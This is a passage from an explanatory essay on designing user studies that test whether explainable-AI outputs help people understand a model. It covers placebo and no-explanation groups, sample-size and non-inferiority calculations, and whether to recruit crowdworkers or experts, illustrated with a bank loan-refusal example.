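The comparison makes a disappointing result easier to interpret. A gain of 0.02 is poor when the files could add 0.15, so the explanation or the clerks' training needs work. The same gain would be respectable if the files could add only 0.03.

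Hullman points out that an explanation computed from the file and the model cannot help an ideal decision-maker, who already uses all the information in the file. It can help only people who miss some of that information, a conclusion close to Chen and colleagues' theorem.

The approach improves on a satisfaction survey by tying a claim to a result that can turn out badly and by exposing tasks on which no explanation could have helped. It also allows for decisions other than the clerk's, such as Hullman's example of a person who has been denied a loan and has to decide whether to change her application.

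But someone has to fix the scoring rule in advance, and people may want an explanation because they disagree with that rule. A reader commenting on Hullman's post imagines a loan officer who learns that the system rejected an applicant because being transgender makes her job less secure. The officer might grant the loan anyway. Measured by repayments, the explanation could have made the decision worse, though many people would say the decision was better. The same reader argues that subjecting people to an unexplained decision fails to respect them as persons, and that an explanation may partly make up for this. According to another comment, a radiologist who is responsible for a diagnosis may refuse to use a system whose reasoning she can't review, however accurate it is.

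Hullman agrees that explanations can be valuable when researchers have misspecified the decision problem, and says the paper ends on this point. She thinks this would be a good reason for explainable-AI research to be vague, but doubts that it is the reason in most cases.

The reply is strongest for people who contest or audit decisions. An auditor doesn't know beforehand which fault she will find, so nobody can list the possible states and score her answers. She needs to be able to ask new questions about the system and work out the answers, which is close to what understanding means on the abilities account. An applicant who appeals is in a similar position. Measuring whether clerks decide more accurately with feature scores doesn't establish whether she could use those scores to discover that the bank counted a debt she has repaid. Researchers can test that by giving applicants a refusal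 that contains such an error and asking them what went wrong.

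## Designing a user study that can show understanding

A study in which applicants look for the error in a refusal can still go wrong in many ways. Pičulin and colleagues analysed 607 explainable-AI papers with user studies and found that most of the studies lacked reproducibility, a discussion of their limitations, a comparison with a baseline, or placebo explanations. Most of the participants and tasks also poorly matched real users and the settings they work in.

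Without a baseline and a placebo, nobody can tell how much the explanation itself contributed. And if a study tests students instead of radiologists, the result may not hold for radiologists. Suh and colleagues found that many human tests used college students even though the intended users were experts, and that some papers never described their participants.

Weak studies may also make explanations look better than they are. *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* combined the results of experiments with 4,589 participants and found that studies at higher risk of bias reported larger gains in how well people did a task with an AI's help. It didn't analyse how well people understood the AI, but a missing control group could inflate a score on a prediction test in much the same way.

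### Whether better definitions should come first

Moshkovitz and colleagues think the problem starts before study design, because explainability researchers developed methods without settling what they were for. Of the 617 conference papers they examined, 77% proposed a new method, but only 11% formally defined what an explanation should achieve. The 34 people they surveyed named a total of 40 different methods. About half had chosen a method because it was easy to implement or well documented, and 29% because rigorous research supported it.

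They want the field to put definitions, evaluation and real applications ahead of new methods, though they don't call for a pause in developing them. They also answer several objections, including that foundational work takes years while a quick new method can help practitioners now. They reply that careful groundwork will save more effort than it takes.

Moshkovitz and colleagues argue that explainability lacks the clear sign of progress that deep learning had, when anyone could see whether a new network made better predictions. This is their reply to a better objection, that explainability might advance as deep learning did, through trial and error with theory following later.

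This is a good reply, but it is a stronger argument for better tests than for definitions. Engineers could compare two networks without agreeing on what intelligence is, and a bank can find out whether its applicants can predict the effect of paying off a debt while researchers still disagree about what an explanation is. Moshkovitz and colleagues allow for this, since they accept that researchers can start from any of the problems they list.

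They end with a checklist for papers: a precise definition, claims that an experiment could refute, a test of faithfulness, a real use, and an evaluation with users in the intended setting. In *Explainability Research Must Focus on Foundations rather than Ad hoc Methods*, a personal account by one of the team, Srinivas (2026) adds that missing some of these doesn't make a paper bad, and that the team's own papers miss some too. But Srinivas says researchers should consider removing any claim they can't easily test.

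Srinivas also hopes the field will one day agree on a shared challenge, as computer vision did with ImageNet. For tests with people, the joint paper rejects a single benchmark because tasks and users differ too much. That seems right, since one benchmark score could not show both whether a bank's applicants understand an explanation and whether a hospital's radiologists do.

### Turning a claim into questions

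"Users understand the explanation" is too vague to test. *WebXAII* (2025), which presents free software for running such studies, repeats the advice to define an explanation's purpose so that the hypotheses are explicit before the experiment begins. The bank's claim might be that loan applicants who see the list of scores can predict more accurately whether a given change to an application would get it approved. This claim specifies the users, the ability and the comparison, and it could turn out to be false.

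The ability being tested determines the kind of question. This study tests counterfactual simulation, so participants see a refused application with its list of scores and say whether the system would approve a changed version. The bank gets the correct answers by running the model on the changed applications, and half of the changes should alter the decision.

Participants shouldn't be able to answer the questions from common sense alone. Nearly everyone believes that less debt helps an applicant, so the test needs applications for which halving the debt doesn't change the outcome. It also needs cases where a likely misreading of the explanation gives the wrong answer. For example, a participant who thinks that the factor with the worst score is always the one to fix should see an applicant for whom fixing the second-worst factor would have been enough.

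If the bank claimed that applicants can state the system's rule, it would have to mark answers given in people's own words. Baer and colleagues had two people independently mark 200 such answers as right, wrong or containing no rule. The two markers agreed on 173 and settled the rest by discussion. Ideally, markers don't know which explanation each participant saw.

The test should use different applications from the ones participants practised on. Whether the explanation should stay on the screen during the test depends on how people will use it. An applicant has the bank's letter in front of her when she decides what to do, so participants in her role should be able to see the explanation during the test. An engineer may study a few explanations and then have to predict how the model will behave on other cases, so a test of that use should present new cases without explanations.

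### A group with no explanation and a group with a placebo

The simplest adequate design has three groups, as in the pension study by Shymanski and colleagues: one without an explanation, one with a placebo and one with the real explanation. The researcher assigns people to the groups at random. Suppose the groups correctly predict 60%, 64% and 70% of the bank's decisions, respectively. The real explanation then raised accuracy by 10 percentage points compared with no explanation. The placebo raised it by four, perhaps because having a text to read made people slow down. The other six points came from the information about the system in the real explanation.

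*Not All Explanations are Created Equal* (2025) calls comparison with a group that gets no explanation flawed, because almost any explanation that isn't obviously false will leave people more satisfied than none. This objection is strong when the study measures satisfaction, but has less force when it asks questions with correct answers, since an uninformative text can't tell people what the model will do. Even then, a placebo group that reads such a text is needed to find out how much the extra reading contributed.

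A placebo can't replace the unexplained group either. For the bank's list, an empty sentence such as "The system assessed your application against our lending criteria" is a safe placebo, but it looks nothing like a list of scores. A list copied from another applicant looks right, but its scores are wrong for this applicant and could mislead people. If the group with the real list then does better than the placebo group, the real list may have helped or the false one may have done harm, and researchers need the unexplained group to tell which.

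### Checking the format and fixing the plan

People who can't read a chart won't learn anything about the model from it. A short check before the test can separate them from people who can read the chart but don't understand the model. For example, the bank could ask which factor on its list counted most against an applicant, which anyone who can read the list will get right.

Before assigning anyone to a group, Baer and colleagues excluded people who failed their comprehension check twice. The order matters because a difficult check given only to the people with the explanation would remove that group's weakest members, and the group would then score higher even if the explanation were useless. The bank can avoid this by teaching everyone to read a list of scores, using an unrelated example, before it forms the groups.

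Excluding people also narrows what the study can claim. If a fifth of applicants can't read the list, a result from the other four fifths doesn't describe applicants in general. The bank could keep everyone in the main analysis and use the check only to help explain the results. Passing a check doesn't guarantee understanding, as some of Baer and colleagues' participants still described only the colours of the heatmap.

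The researcher should then preregister the study by publishing the hypotheses, sample size, exclusion rules and planned analysis before collecting any data. This discourages trying several analyses and reporting only the one that worked. Baer and colleagues preregistered five comparisons and did not correct for multiple comparisons, arguing that each answered a separate question. The three reductions they found would have remained significant at a threshold five times as strict, so the choice made no difference here.

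### How many people the study needs

The number of participants depends on how much people's scores vary and how small a difference the researcher wants to detect. For two groups of *n* people, with standard deviations *s*₁ and *s*₂, the smallest difference that a study can reliably detect is roughly

δ = (1.645 + 0.842) × √[(*s*₁² + *s*₂²) / *n*]

The first number comes from a one-tailed test at the 5% level, which can detect a difference in one direction only. The second comes from a power of 80%, meaning the study has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of size δ if it exists.

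Baer and colleagues had to guess the standard deviation in advance. They treated every score between 35% and 95% as equally likely, which gives 60/√12 = 17.3 points. With 50 people per group,

δ = 2.487 × √[(17.3² + 17.3²) / 50] = 8.6 points

The scores turned out to vary more. The standard deviation was 23.7 points for people with fully correct heatmaps and 17.9 for people with the 85% version. With these values and the 51 people who were in each group, the smallest detectable difference rises to 10.3 points. The observed difference was 6.6. Solving the formula for *n* gives the number of people needed to detect smaller differences:

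| Standard deviations | Difference to detect | People per group |
|---|---|---|
| 17.3 and 17.3 (assumed) | 8.6 points | 50 |
| 23.7 and 17.9 (observed) | 10.3 points | 51 |
| 23.7 and 17.9 (observed) | 6.6 points | about 125 |
| 23.7 and 17.9 (observed) | 5.0 points | about 218 |

Researchers should expect a wide spread in scores when an explanation works for some people and not for others. If half of a group answers 90% of questions correctly and the other half guesses between two options, the standard deviation of scores over 20 questions is about 22 percentage points. A pilot study with a few dozen people would give a better estimate of the spread than an assumed value.

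The figure of 125 people per group is only an illustration, because the observed difference of 6.6 points is uncertain. The true difference could be twice as large or close to zero. It is better to plan for the smallest difference that would matter to users. A one-tailed test also can't show that an explanation made people do worse, which does happen. A study would need about 160 people per group to detect a 6.6-point difference in either direction.

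### When no difference was found

A result that isn't statistically significant can mean that two explanations work about equally well, or that the study was too small to tell them apart. Baer and colleagues had one result of each kind. Their comparison of 85% correct and fully correct heatmaps (p = .059) left a serious loss possible. Their comparison of 55% and 70% correct heatmaps (p = .23) suggests that the two work about equally well, since the 95% confidence interval runs only from a loss of 7.0 points to a gain of 3.2.

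A non-inferiority test turns this into a yes-or-no question. The researcher first sets a margin, the loss that would be large enough to matter. Baer and colleagues chose 10 points, or two more errors in 20 questions. The test assumes that the true loss is at least that large and asks whether the data contradict the assumption:

*t* = (margin − observed loss) / standard error of the difference

For 55% against 70% correctness, this is (10 − 1.9)/2.59 ≈ 3.1. A value this large would be very unlikely if the true loss were 10 points (p = .001), so Baer and colleagues could conclude there was no meaningful difference. For 85% against 100%, it is (10 − 6.6)/4.18 ≈ 0.8, which is quite compatible with a loss of 10 points (p = .21).

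The result depends heavily on the margin. With a margin of 20 points, both comparisons would have passed easily. The researcher therefore has to fix the margin in advance and justify it by how much an extra error would harm the user.

Two useless explanations will also pass the test, since neither is worse than the other. The participants with 70% and 55% correct heatmaps were all close to guessing, so the finding of no meaningful difference isn't evidence that either heatmap helps. A researcher who wants to show that an explanation adds nothing worthwhile can compare it with the placebo. If the data rule out the placebo group doing worse by the margin or more, the real explanation's information gave people no benefit of that size.

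### Analysing people and questions, and reporting who failed

If 100 people answer 20 questions each, the 2,000 answers aren't independent, because a careful participant will do well on most questions and most participants will get an easy question right. Calculating one score per person accounts for the dependence between answers from the same person, but not between answers to the same question.

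Suppose the list of scores helps a lot with some loan applications and not at all with others, so that the gain has a standard deviation of 15 points across applications. A test with ten applications then leaves an uncertainty of 15/√10 = 4.7 points in the average gain, however many people take part. With 40 applications, the uncertainty falls to 2.4 points. The bank could write 200 applications, give each participant a random 20, and analyse the answers with a mixed-effects model, a kind of regression that treats both the people and the applications as samples from larger populations.

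An average also hides how many people did not understand the explanation, as it did in Baer and colleagues' study. The bank might improve the list if everyone understood it a little, but might instead offer some applicants a conversation with a clerk if half understood it and half guessed.

A simple remedy is for researchers to choose a threshold beforehand and report the share of people who reach it. Someone who guesses on 20 two-choice questions gets 16 or more right only about 0.6% of the time, so 16 is a sensible threshold for concluding that a person can predict the model. Researchers should also report who fell below it, for example whether they had less education or less experience with loans, and how many people failed the format check or dropped out.

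Scores from the practice phase can help explain the failures. Baer and colleagues' participants who saw fully correct heatmaps were scoring above chance as a group by the seventh practice curve. The groups that saw other versions never clearly rose above chance in 20 curves. A few more curves might have helped some individuals, but the groups with inaccurate heatmaps showed no sign of catching up.

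Other researchers need a study's questions, data and analysis code to check it. Baer and colleagues published all three. *Human-Centered Explainability in Interactive Information Systems* (2025), a survey that found limited rigour in many user studies, recommends standard reporting guidelines.

### The same steps for a prototype and a policy

The developers of a prototype model that classifies mammograms might claim that radiologists can predict which scans it will classify as malignant if they see which earlier scans it matched. To test this, the study should ask radiologists to predict the model's output on new scans in which the possible reasons for a match, such as the edge of a mass and its brightness, vary independently.

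The display shouldn't show the class labels or similarity scores, because radiologists could use them to answer without looking at the pictures. To test a claim that the full display helps, including the labels and scores, the developers can show it to a separate group. They can use patches chosen at random from earlier cases as a placebo. For the format check, the radiologist points out which part of the new scan the system compared with the old one.

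In Gyevnar and Towers' game world, a soldier follows a learned policy to protect farmers from skeletons. To test the claim that people can tell what he is trying to achieve by watching clips of his most important moments, a study needs a goal identification task. Participants would see several soldiers, each trained on a different reward, in the same situations and identify each one's goal.

Clips of random moments also show how the soldier behaves, so they would not be a placebo here, but they make a useful extra group for testing whether the choice of moments matters. A tour of the map without the soldier is closer to a placebo. To check the format, the developers can ask participants what happened in a clip, such as whether the soldier crossed the bridge.

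The developers may also want to know whether people can predict the soldier's moves. Gyevnar and Towers suggest asking people to predict several actions ahead, or to identify the action the agent considers worst. They also recommend recording how long people take, though they warn that this measure is very noisy.

The claim could instead be that the explanation helps a person work with the soldier, for example when that person controls a farmer. To test this, Gyevnar and Towers propose counting how often the two get in each other's way or attempt the same job. The team's total score is easier to measure, but a good team can reach a high score without any explanation. Fewer conflicts between the two would show that the explanation improved coordination, but not necessarily understanding.

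### Crowdworkers, experts and what a study costs

Most of the larger studies in this field recruit people from sites such as Mechanical Turk and Prolific. *Towards Better User Requirements* (2022) objects that Mechanical Turk workers don't represent any specific field, need or context of use. This makes them unsuitable for testing some claims, but not all. Baer and colleagues, for example, wanted participants with no relevant knowledge, so that only the heatmap could help them. Members of the public are also reasonable participants for a study of loan refusals, although people who have applied for a loan would be better.

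They can't stand in for radiologists or fraud analysts, whose expertise may either help them read an explanation or mislead them.

AIhub's *Are model explanations useful in practice* (2023) draws on a study in which Amarasinghe and colleagues tested explanations for e-commerce fraud detection with realistic stakes. The participants were fraud analysts, the intended users of such explanations. Popular explanation methods did not improve their performance. The article reports the same disappointing pattern for other real uses that had motivated the methods, and notes that other researchers were finding the same at the time.

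This is better evidence about fraud analysts than any number of crowdworkers could supply, but it concerns their decisions rather than their understanding. It would take little extra time to test understanding too, by asking the same analysts a few questions about what the model would do with an altered transaction.

The realistic study was hard to run because the analysts had to take time away from their daily work, and AIhub calls for more efficient ways to evaluate explanations. Baer and colleagues, by contrast, paid each participant £3, or £600 for all 200 before any fees. Two groups of 125 would have cost £750. In a study with lay people, recruiting too few participants saves little money compared with the work of designing the test.

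The small number of available experts limits what a study can detect. If 40 radiologists are split into two groups of 20, and their scores have a standard deviation of 20 points, the study can reliably detect only a difference of about 16 points. If all 40 work under both conditions, each radiologist can be compared with herself. With a correlation of 0.5 between a person's two scores, the smallest detectable difference then falls to about 8 points.

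A radiologist tested both with and without explanations can't forget what the explanations taught her about the model. Varying the order doesn't fully solve this, because radiologists who see the explanations first still carry what they learned into the condition without them. Using a different model for each condition avoids the problem if the models are about equally hard to predict and the researcher varies which one comes with explanations.

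A sensible compromise is to save experts' time for questions only they can answer. Lay participants can identify confusing instructions and unreadable charts, and language models may help shorten a list of candidate explanations beforehand. Moshkovitz and colleagues also suggest checking whether an automatic measure predicts people's performance on a particular task, and then using it only for that task. They regard such measures as a complement to tests on people.

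A bank needs these compromises less than a hospital does, because its end users are members of the public and it can produce every correct answer by running its own model. For roughly the cost of Baer and colleagues' study, it could learn whether people can use its list of scores before sending it to thousands of applicants.
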